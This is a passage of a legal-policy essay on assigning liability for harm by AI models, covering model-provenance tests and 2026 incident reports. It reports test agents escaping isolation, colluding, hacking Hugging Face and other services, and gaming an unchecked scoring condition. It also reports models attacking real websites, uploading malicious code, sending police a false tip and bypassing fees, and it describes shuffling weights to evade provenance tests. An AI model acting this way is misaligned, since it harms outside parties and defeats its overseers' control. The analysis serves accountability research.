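These statistics mostly describe models that could not have attacked the hospital. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the August report, models with fewer than a billion parameters made up 83 per cent of all downloads of models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion made up 1 per cent. Downloads were also concentrated in a few models, with 1.5 per cent of models receiving 99.2 per cent of downloads and 85.6 per cent receiving fewer than 200 each. A liability rule for frontier models would cover a much smaller and better-known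 group than the millions of models on the site.

### Comparing weights

Investigators who suspect that an uploader has lied, or who find a model with no description, can examine the model itself. The strongest tests compare its weights with those of possible parents. A model's weights start as random numbers, which training adjusts. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's trained weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the derivative keeps traces of the parent's random start. Two models trained from scratch share no such traces, even if they learned from the same text.

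Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built statistical tests on this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, in an arbitrary order set by the random start. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change how the model behaves. A tester can therefore make 99 shuffled copies of the developer's model and measure how closely each copy and the original match the suspect model, number by number. If the original matches best, that is evidence that the two models are related. An unrelated suspect would produce this result only about one time in 100, because the original would be no more likely than any of the copies to match best.

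A faster version of the test gives much stronger evidence. It pairs each unit in one model with the unit it most resembles in the other. If one model is derived from the other, units tend to pair with those in the same position, whereas the pairs are in random order if the models are unrelated. With thousands of units, the probability of the positions lining up by chance is almost zero.

The team tried these tests on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The models formed 210 pairs, 69 of them related, and the tests identified all 69. One derivative, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as its parent, Llama 2, had received. The faster test still put the probability of such a match arising by chance below 1 in 10<sup>307</sup>. The team also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from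 the French company Mistral, descended from a larger version of Llama 2.

Anyone who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort and doesn't change what the model does. The team therefore designed a version that is harder to defeat. It pairs up the units twice, using two sets of signals from the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. The team believes that nobody can generally shuffle one set without the other and keep the model working. To simulate a determined attempt to evade the test, they replaced a layer's main block of weights with a new one trained from scratch, repeating this for each of a model's 32 layers in turn. The test still identified the parent every time.

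The tougher version does not give exact probabilities, so its scores could mislead a court. The team trained two models on the same data from different random starts, which made them unrelated by the team's definition, and tested them at four points during training. At the last point the score was 0.027. A court using the common scientific cut-off of 0.05 would have wrongly declared one model a derivative of the other. Related pairs scored so much lower that a court could use a far stricter cut-off with little loss in its ability to detect them.

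A match also doesn't show the direction of descent. It would look much the same if the suspect model came from the developer's model, the developer's model came from the suspect model, or both came from a third model. Release dates will usually settle this if a reliable source has recorded them.

The hospital's main difficulty is getting the weights. An expert could probably identify the base model if the police seize the stranger's computer, but would have no weights to compare if the stranger ran the model on a rented machine and then wiped it.

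### Comparing outputs

Sometimes investigators can use the suspect model but cannot see its weights, for instance when the stranger offers it to other criminals as an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a four-step test for this situation.

1. The tester picks many short, random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation. Almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with the same word, so agreement on it would be worthless as evidence.
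2. The tester gives each prompt to the suspect model and the supposed parent, and records how often they produce the same next token.
3. The tester repeats the comparison between the suspect and several control models, which are similar in purpose to the supposed parent but unrelated to the suspect.
4. A statistical test determines whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every one of the controls.

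Suppose the suspect model agrees with the developer's model on 450 of 1,000 prompts. That figure means little alone, because models that learned from similar text often agree. If the closest control agrees on 300, the extra 150 are hard to explain by chance. If it agrees on 440, the difference is too small to support a claim of descent.

The controls seem to matter. When Zhu and colleagues measured the raw difference between two models' predictions without controls, the results were unreliable. CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, measured as further from its parent than two unrelated models did.

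Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Their method had a precision of 90 to 95 per cent, so 5 to 10 of every 100 models it identified as derivatives were not. Its recall was 80 to 90 per cent, so it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 real derivatives. These error rates may not hold for much larger models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, whereas Chinese open models of 2026 have up to 2.78 trillion.

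A test with a measured precision of 90 per cent can still fail to show that a claim is more likely true than false, the usual standard in a civil court, because precision depends on how many of the tested pairs are really related. Suppose the hospital's experts test 50 possible parents, only one of which is right. If the test has an 85 per cent chance of identifying the right one and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, the experts can expect 0.85 correct matches and 0.98 false ones. A developer identified on this evidence alone would be slightly more likely to be the wrong one. The experts would need other evidence to shorten the list first, or a much stricter cut-off.

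Heavy retraining can also make a derivative unrecognisable, and two unrelated models may look alike because they learned from the same data. An expert could check for shared data if developers disclosed their training data, but developers increasingly do not. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025.

The more serious weakness is that Nikolić and colleagues assumed that the modifier was not trying to fool the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs detailed access to the supposed parent but only text answers from the suspect, makes the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a company that quietly breaks a licence, but much less so for a criminal who knows that investigators will look for the model's origin. Investigators must also be able to query the suspect model to run any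 of these tests. The hospital may have only its network logs, which record the commands the attacker's system sent. The logs might contain hints, but investigators cannot use them to get answers to 1,000 new prompts.

### Planted fingerprints

A developer can prepare for these problems by planting a fingerprint before release. It trains the model to give a strange, fixed reply to a secret phrase that no ordinary user would type. Later, it enters the phrase into a suspect model and checks for the reply. One match might be a coincidence or a leak, but correct replies to ten different phrases would be convincing, and the check takes minutes.

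Further training may weaken a fingerprint, and someone who discovers the phrase can train the model to stop giving the reply or filter the reply out. Someone could also plant a rival's fingerprint in an unrelated model to shift the blame, so the developer would need to deposit the phrases with a neutral party before release and reveal only some of them in each case.

Developers currently want to recognise their models so that they can enforce licences or expose copying. Under absolute liability, a fingerprint would mainly help other people claim compensation from them, so a developer would have no reason to plant one and some reason to discard the original weights that a comparison requires. A legislator who wanted to rely on these tests would have to require developers to keep the weights, and probably to plant fingerprints too.

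### Merging and distillation

Merged models have more than one parent, so a test that names only the closest match gives an incomplete answer. Wei and colleagues found 14,455 merged models, about 2 per cent of those in their family trees. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tests a list of candidates and discards unrelated ones, leaving a set that contains every true source with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 per cent.

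Joint and several liability would suit this case, because the hospital would need only one solvent defendant from the set. Channelling would suit it badly, because a rule that puts all liability on "the original developer" does not work when there are two. Comparing weights can sometimes show which parts of a merged model came from which parent. Zhu and colleagues found that some components of one hybrid model, StripedHyena, matched Mistral's, while others did not. But a parent that supplied 60 per cent of a merged model's weights did not necessarily supply 60 per cent of the merged model's ability to break into networks.

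People often merge models that descend from the same base, because averaging tends to work better on similar models. Such a merge does not hide the original developer, but it does make it harder to tell the modifiers apart.

Distillation is a bigger problem because it copies no weights. Zhu and colleagues class a distilled model as independent of its source, so their tests are not meant to detect it. Comparing outputs might reveal a resemblance, but this would be weak evidence because so many models learn from one another's published answers. The best proof would probably be a record in the source developer's logs of one customer sending millions of requests suitable for distillation.

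A legislator could reasonably decide that distillation ends the original developer's liability. Someone who distils a model has to gather its answers, supply another model or train one from scratch, and pay for the training, and so looks much more like a new developer than a modifier. The exception would need a limit, because otherwise a company could distil its own dangerous model, publish the copy through a subsidiary with no assets and avoid liability.

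### Whose contribution caused the damage

If the tests work and everyone agrees that the stranger started from the developer's model, the developer would still say that its model refused to attack hospitals until the stranger's further training removed the safeguards. The hospital would reply that the model learned how to break into networks from the developer's training, and that the stranger's small amount of training only made that ability usable.

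Both are right, and an experiment would show it. Experts could build a copy of the hospital's network as it stood on the day of the attack, cut it off from the internet, and let attackers of similar skill try to break in with different tools. These invented figures illustrate what the results might look like.

| What the attacker has | Successful attacks per 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| No AI model | 5 |
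| The developer's model as released | 6 |
| The developer's model with its refusals removed | 60 |
| A rival open-weight model with its refusals removed | 55 |

Without the developer's weights, and with no other model to use, the attacker's success rate falls from 60 to 5, a drop of 55 points. Without the stranger's alteration, it falls from 60 to 6, a drop of 54. These contributions add up to 109 points, although the altered model raised the success rate by only 55. Each contribution was almost useless without the other, so responsibility cannot be divided between them by subtraction. A court could divide the compensation equally or according to fault, as the treaty does between States whose satellites collide, but it would have to choose on grounds of fairness, not measurement.

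The last row supports the developer's best argument, that the stranger would otherwise have used a rival model and done nearly as well. Measured against the rival, the developer's release added 5 points instead of 55. Good substitutes seem to exist. In a software engineering test that 凤凰网 reported, two open models from different Chinese companies, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each completed 69 per cent of the tasks.

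Even establishing that the 5-point difference was real would take many attempts. With 100 attempts each, two equally dangerous models could easily produce results of 60 and 55. The experts would need about 1,500 attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent level.

A court deciding on compensation should compare the altered model with no model. If it compared the altered model with the rival model instead, the rival's developer could use the same argument in the next case, and no victim would recover from either developer. The British and Indian delegates who negotiated the space treaty asked whether the damage would have happened but for the launching, and nobody suggested that a State could escape liability by showing that another country's satellite might have hit the same farm. The comparison with no model is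 also easier to measure, because a gap of 55 points shows up clearly in 100 attempts.

The developer's argument deserves more weight when a legislator decides which models the rule should cover. Liability is meant partly to make developers think harder before releasing a model. If equally capable weights have been public for a year, withholding one more model protects almost nobody. A legislator could therefore limit the rule to models that, on the day of release, were clearly more dangerous than anything already available. Only the first developer to publish a new dangerous ability would then be liable for it. But victims of later models with the same ability would have no claim under the rule, even if those models did more damage in total.

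Hosted models raise fewer of these problems. The developer's logs may show what the attacker asked for and how the model answered, and the developer's safeguards were in force at the time. The main remaining question is whether the attacker could have done the damage without the service.

### What a register would add

States register satellites so that others can find out whose they are. A similar register of model releases could list each frontier model's developer, home country, release date and declared parent models. It could also hold a checksum, a short code computed from the file of weights. Identical files have the same checksum, so an investigator could identify an unaltered copy in seconds. The checksum would not identify the stranger's version, because changing even one weight changes the checksum completely and the stranger changed many.

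The register would help trace altered copies only if it held a secure copy of each model's weights, or if developers had to keep one and produce it for a court. An expert could then use the weight tests to compare a suspect model with every registered one, and the dated entries would help show which of two related models came first. Storing frontier weights in one place would create a target for thieves. That matters little for open weights, which anyone can download, but hosted models would be safer if their developers kept the copies.

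Voluntary records are a poor guide to how complete a register's entries would be, but they suggest which ones people would neglect. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to turn the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads into standard inventories of what went into each model. The basic fields that the format requires were always complete, but fields that relied on someone writing useful information, such as a model's limitations and safety risks, were often weak or empty. A register should therefore consist mainly of facts that a machine can supply or check.

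Registering every derivative would be unrealistic because no regulator could examine them all. The number of public models on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, which is about 2,500 a day.

The sites that distribute models could do some of this testing, because they already hold the weights. If a site compared each day's 2,500 uploads with 100 registered models, it would make 250,000 comparisons a day. A cut-off of 5 per cent would produce about 12,500 false alarms a day. A cut-off of one in a billion, which real derivatives easily passed in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, would produce about one every 11 years. The site could then correct a missing or false parent entry without relying on the uploader's honesty. It would still have only an account name for the uploader, unless the law also required it to check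 identities.

Even a well-run register would not have included the altered model in the hospital case, because the stranger altered it privately and never uploaded it. The register would also miss distilled models and any release by a developer in a country that had not joined. If the police recovered the altered weights, they could use the register to find the original developer within days. With only the hospital's logs, they would get a list of companies whose models could have caused the harm, and the hospital would need some other way to choose between them.

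## Incident reports from 2026: agents that caused damage outside their developer

For a few days in July 2026, the staff of Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into their systems but, much like the hospital, did not know whose it was. Then OpenAI discovered that the models were its own and said so. That case and several others that AI companies disclosed over the following months allow a first comparison of the treaty's rule with real events. The important difference from the hospital case is that the developers themselves were running the models, usually in a test, and no stranger had altered them.

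### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident were among the 198 unsolved ones. Some agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems.

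From 10 July, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, copied a limited amount of private data and collected passwords for internal systems. They gained nothing from the intrusion. Most already had the right answers and were trying to meet another condition that OpenAI's scoring program did not check.

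Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it with Hugging Face's announcement. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", both running with reduced safeguards. A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also reported that the agents had used four accounts belonging to other people, on four other services that it did not name. The agents had sent traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two.

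In the fuller account of 26 August, OpenAI identified one more outside platform, Modal, where an agent had taken over a customer's application. OpenAI attributed most of the break-in to the research prototype. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

### Warnings, and the word "rogue"

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face incident. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use the company's disclosures to build a timeline. On 26 May a team noticed an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial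 repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents turned to Hugging Face three days later. The company began shutting down the research models on 23 July. On 29 July, 64 days after the first warning, it found a last version still running.

OpenAI says the people who handled the alert of 5 July did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant. It accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It did not mention the warnings of May and June in its statement of 21 July or its updates of 28 and 29 July.

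Many newspapers told the story differently. The German broadcaster DW, for example, reported in its headline that a model "went rogue" (Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), although OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not contain the word "rogue". Nguyen and colleagues object to this language, and to "autonomous" and "misaligned". They argue that a model's actions result from people's decisions about its goals and safeguards. In their view, if investigators begin by asking why the model behaved as it did, the company can present the incident as a strange new event that nobody could have foreseen. Nguyen and colleagues would first ask who designed the test, who saw the alerts and who let it continue.

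OpenAI's own findings give them a good deal of support. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that an existing monitoring system, which it had not switched on for this test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if OpenAI made careless decisions about the test, its description of what happened as "dangerous actions that no human directed" still seems accurate, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face and some of them refused to join in.

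The wording matters more under some standards of liability than others. Under a fault rule, a company may win by persuading a court that its agents' behaviour was unforeseeable. Under a strict rule like the one in the Anchorage explosives case, it might argue that the behaviour was a highly extraordinary event. Under absolute liability, neither argument would help the company, so the victim would not have to answer them. The drawback is that a court would have no reason to examine the decisions that Nguyen and colleagues want examined, so regulators would have to do it instead.

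The July case therefore supports absolute liability less than it first appears to. The hospital needs the rule because the developer in its case took every usual precaution. Hugging Face might well be able to prove carelessness by pointing to three warnings and the decision to restart the tests. But it has that evidence mainly because OpenAI published the facts, and a developer facing a large claim might publish less.

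### Lawsuits and inquiries

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first suit, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to do so. It asks for an order forbidding this in future and does not seek damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that nobody seems to have publicly sued an AI developer before over damage done by its own rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The press does not seem to have reported any ruling by early December.

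LASST must prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is one of two difficulties that absolute liability would remove, at least for a direct victim. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case. In July, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins also said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that breaking into a website violates hacking law only if the offender does it knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI's people either knew what the agents were doing or deliberately avoided finding out (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

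The other difficulty is that LASST was not the victim. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the injury LASST claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. If a liability rule for AI counted that time as damage, any organisation whose staff spent time discussing the break-in could claim compensation from OpenAI.

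California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a second suit on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a "public nuisance", meaning that they endanger the community at large. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to change those practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from them. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose a flawed environment for testing models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

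Bonta also accuses OpenAI of giving him little beyond public material in response to his subpoenas and of withholding the full list of incidents it knows about (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, his experience resembles Canada's with the Soviet embassy, except that he can ask a judge to enforce his subpoenas.

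Nguyen and colleagues list several other authorities that are investigating: a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), the coalition told OpenAI's chief executive that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Florida, which had already sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Members of Congress have also introduced bills in response to the incident.

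None of this would compensate Hugging Face. LASST wants an injunction, and Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender its profits, which may have little to do with what Hugging Face lost. Hugging Face is not a party to the LASST suit, and LASST's founder attributes Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons". The two companies worked closely on the investigation, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted security models. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Governments have often preferred not to press claims against countries they deal with every day, and a company may be just as reluctant to press one against an important partner, even under a generous liability rule.

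### Anthropic's disclosures

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the intrusions to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner had built all the tests involved.

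Anthropic later judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. Each case involved a single agent, which kept to its assigned exercise and did not hide its actions. Yet when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its behavior.

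On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, including one involving the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. On 18 July, at 11:27 p.m., the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the wording and dates.

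Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. According to press accounts, the company told the police on 7 October; Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, when it had finished its technical review. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

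In the other incidents, Claude models ran commands on a university's server, used access codes they had found to query a local government's property map, and searched a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

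### Who would pay, and to whom

The liable party is easy to identify in the July case. OpenAI trained the models, designed the test environment and ran the agents, so no one else who modified, hosted or used the models could share the liability. OpenAI might try to recover from the company whose software contained the flaw that let the agents reach the internet. Under the treaty, that company would resemble the supplier of a small component, and Dembling thought such a supplier's State should not be liable. OpenAI would have to rely on its contract with the software company.

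Anthropic's security tests had two possible launchers, because Anthropic supplied the model and its partner built the test, much as one State might launch a rocket from another's range. Joint and several liability works well here. The company whose website the model attacked could claim full compensation from Anthropic, leaving Anthropic to settle with a partner it has a contract with. The treaty's drafters expected launching States to settle claims this way, so the tests fit the treaty's scheme better than an open-weight release does.

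A rule copied exactly from the treaty would still not compensate Hugging Face or the city of Philadelphia, because the liable State would be their own, the United States. The Florida family with a hole in its roof was excluded for the same reason. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI in an American court, but American law would set the standard of liability.

Australia is the clearest example of a foreign victim. LASST's complaint lists Australian government websites among the other targets of OpenAI's agents, and one agent got into a portal of Medicare, the national health scheme. Australia could present a claim to the United States without proving fault, and because the systems are its own, it would not have to persuade anyone else to act for it. It would still have to decide whether recovering the cost of checking a few websites justified a diplomatic claim against an ally.

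### Is access to data damage?

The agents in the July case injured nobody and, as far as OpenAI's accounts show, broke no equipment. Under the treaty's definition, Hugging Face would have to show that property was lost or damaged. Its best argument would be that it could not safely use the servers and the stolen passwords until staff had checked or replaced them. A court that accepted Canada's reasoning about its clean-up costs would probably make OpenAI pay for this work.

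Claims for copied data are harder to make, because the owner still has the data. The most promising claim is for the test data that GPT-5.6 Sol agents put in a public dataset. Test answers are valuable only while they are secret, so publishing them may have destroyed most of their usefulness even though the data itself was unchanged. Under Schwartz and Berlin's test of usefulness, the owner has a claim. But the owner may be a Hugging Face customer, in which case Hugging Face could not claim the loss as its own. Most private data would still be useful after publication, so its owners would need a separate rule for breaches of confidence.

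Most of the $100 million Delangue requested would fall outside any such claim, because computing power for new defences would go beyond restoration and leave Hugging Face better protected than before the break-in. OpenAI could still agree to such a contribution in a settlement, as the Soviet Union agreed to a round sum without accepting any particular item in the claim against it. OpenAI's accounts do not include a figure for what the break-in cost Hugging Face, so it is hard to judge how large the request was by comparison.

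The false tip caused almost no loss that money could repair. Somebody at the police department had to search the records, which may have taken an hour or two. The State agency whose database the model searched has a clearer claim, for the unpaid fee. But if a detective had believed the tip and arrested someone who lived on that street, that person would have suffered far greater damage than the agency did. Anthropic could then argue that the detective's decision came between the model and the arrest, and that argument might succeed under a rule that requires a fairly direct cause.

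The police complained that nobody told them for two months. Compensation does not address that delay, because a developer that owed only the cost of the damage would have owed Philadelphia about the same whether it reported the tip in a day or in a year. A duty to report incidents would need its own deadline and penalty. So would a duty to answer victims' questions, which could have helped Canada.

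### Defences, amounts and enforcement

Under the treaty's only defence, OpenAI would have to prove gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. Unknown flaws would hardly qualify. The exposed login details are a better argument, but they belonged to Hugging Face's users, whose carelessness might reduce their own claims but not Hugging Face's. The Philadelphia police only offered the public a form. Anthropic could not use its partner's mistake as a defence, since the treaty has no exception for third-party fault.

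The lack of a liability cap matters little in these cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic could easily pay to rebuild some servers. The cases therefore don't test the main objection to unlimited liability for companies, which is that a developer may owe more than it owns.

Enforcement is more of a problem for small claims than for large ones. Anthropic's delay would not bar Philadelphia's claim, since the treaty's one-year limit would start only when the city found out. But no lawyer would take a case over two hours of a clerk's time. A regulator that collected penalties for many small incidents at once would be more useful than a right to sue over each one.

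### How the developers became known

In both main cases, the victim learned from the developer whose model it was. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but for about four days the attempt to identify the developer had failed. OpenAI made the connection from its own records. The Philadelphia police did not know there was anything to investigate. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, concludes that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. That is true, but OpenAI first had to admit that the agents were its own.

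In a test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. Google says the model stopped each time. Absolute liability could make such silence more common, since a developer that reports an incident would give the victim most of its case. Any rule would have to make hiding an incident more expensive than compensating the victim.

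This also limits what anyone can infer from the incidents about how often agents do damage. The reports come from a few companies that kept detailed records, searched them and decided, or felt obliged, to publish the results. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four models that had reached the open internet, which makes such events look extremely rare, but the false tip was not among them, perhaps because Anthropic was looking for other behaviour. In September Axios reported that the top AI companies were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. An insurer could not set a premium from figures that vary so much with what people count and how hard they look. Nor can anyone conclude from these cases that a developer's own tests are more dangerous than open-weight models, because nobody keeps comparable records of what people do with downloaded weights.

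The public record seems to contain no equally well-documented case of damage done by an altered open-weight model. Criminals have uploaded malware to Hugging Face disguised as popular models, but in those attacks an ordinary malicious program does the harm. Altered open-weight models could still have caused damage without it being documented. If a stranger with downloaded weights had attacked Hugging Face in July, no company would have found the agent's activity in its logs, and the investigation might have ended with the announcement of 16 July. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks.

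### Release as the trigger for liability

Neither the break-in nor the false tip began with a developer publishing a model's weights. OpenAI never intentionally gave up control of the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A law making developers liable for damage that follows a model's release might therefore not cover the best-documented case of an AI agent harming another company.

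The treaty has a partial answer in Article I, which provides that "launching" includes attempted launching. A State must therefore pay for foreign damage even if its rocket explodes on the pad and nothing reaches space. A rule for AI could likewise cover attempted release, including a model that did damage during its last tests before going on sale. It would probably not cover OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The prototype was closer to a rocket engine that a company fires on a test stand and never intends to fly. If that engine tore loose and landed on a farm across the border, lawyers could dispute whether anyone had attempted a launch.

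Some officials already use "release" more broadly than the AI industry, where it normally means making a model available to others. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July 2026. This usage is natural enough, since a factory can release gas by accident. But a statute that did not define the word would likely lead to a dispute over its meaning in the first case.

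Even a clear definition would produce odd results. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale to businesses, so a rule covering damage by any released model would apply to the false tip but not to the far more serious break-in. In the July case, OpenAI's wording suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike the prototype, was already available. If so, Hugging Face could claim for what the Sol agents did but not for what the prototype's agents did on the same servers in the same week. Canada and the United States had objected to excluding nuclear damage from the treaty because claimants could not separate it from the effects of an impact, and the same objection applies here.

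A better rule would have two triggers. A developer would be liable for damage that any model, released or not, does to outsiders while the developer is running it. Release would remain the trigger for copies that other people run. The Anchorage explosives case is a precedent for the first trigger, since the companies were liable for explosives they had only stored. The first trigger is also easier to justify than permanent liability for open weights, because the developer can watch the model, restrict what it can reach and switch it off.

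The first trigger would have to apply even after the developer lost control of the model. Lopez imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills, so that nobody is running it any longer. Lopez says no such agent has yet been documented. If liability depended on who was running the model when the damage occurred, the victims would have nobody to claim against. The treaty avoids this problem with satellites because a launching State stays liable after it loses contact. An AI rule could likewise keep the developer liable for any copy that escaped.

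Developers could object that this would punish safety testing. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out what its models could do, and a company facing absolute liability for every accident might run fewer such tests. But the rule would burden developers little if they isolate their tests properly, and Anthropic has already moved some of its tests offline. A rule with only the first trigger would be more dangerous, because a developer could avoid liability by skipping the tests and publishing the weights, leaving strangers to discover what the model can do.

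## Statutes and bills: how drafters choose the liable party in a chain of developers

A law that makes AI developers pay for damage has to define who counts as the developer. OpenAI trained and ran the models that broke into Hugging Face, so it was clearly the developer in that case. But many models pass through several companies before they cause harm, and American and European drafters disagree about which of those companies should pay. Liability for the following accident would differ under almost every rule they have written.

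Company A, in the United States, trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and publishes the weights. Company B, a small Canadian firm, fine-tunes the model so that it no longer refuses to break into computers, because security testers want such a model. B's training takes 10<sup>22</sup> operations, one twenty-thousandth of A's, and costs perhaps $20,000. B gives the model away to attract consulting customers. H, an American website, hosts the files. D, another Canadian company, builds an agent on B's model to look for weaknesses in its clients' networks. The agent follows a forgotten connection from a client's network into a Belgian hospital's, where it scrambles the records and stops the drug pumps. Two patients die, and the hospital spends $40 million on repairs. Nobody intended any harm. Tests have traced B's model to A's.

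### The treaty's rule and France's alternative

If governments applied the launching State rule to models without changes, Belgium would present a claim on behalf of the hospital and the families. The United States would be a launching State because A released the weights there. Canada would be one only if B's upload or D's decision to switch on the agent counted as a separate launch. Either way, Belgium could collect everything from the United States, which could then ask Canada for a share if Canada was liable too. None of the four companies would owe Belgium anything. The American government would need a domestic law to recover its money from A.

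France's rejected 1968 proposal, applied to companies, would make B and D liable first, because they made and ran the dangerous version, and keep A and H in reserve. Suppose the families' claims bring the total to $45 million, B can raise $1 million and D's insurance pays $9 million. On France's terms, A would pay only if nobody could identify B and D. Both are known, so the victims would go without the other $35 million. A would owe that sum only if the drafter added that the companies in reserve must also cover a shortfall.

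### The ARCH Act's chain of development

The closest thing to the treaty's rule in AI legislation is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a template for American state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit. The institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), justifies the bill on the grounds that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model.

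The Act declares the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and makes the developer strictly liable if the model causes "catastrophic harm". There are four ways to reach that threshold:

- at least 100 deaths, in one event or over twelve months from one developer's models
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, counted in the same way
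- more than $1 billion of property damage over twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

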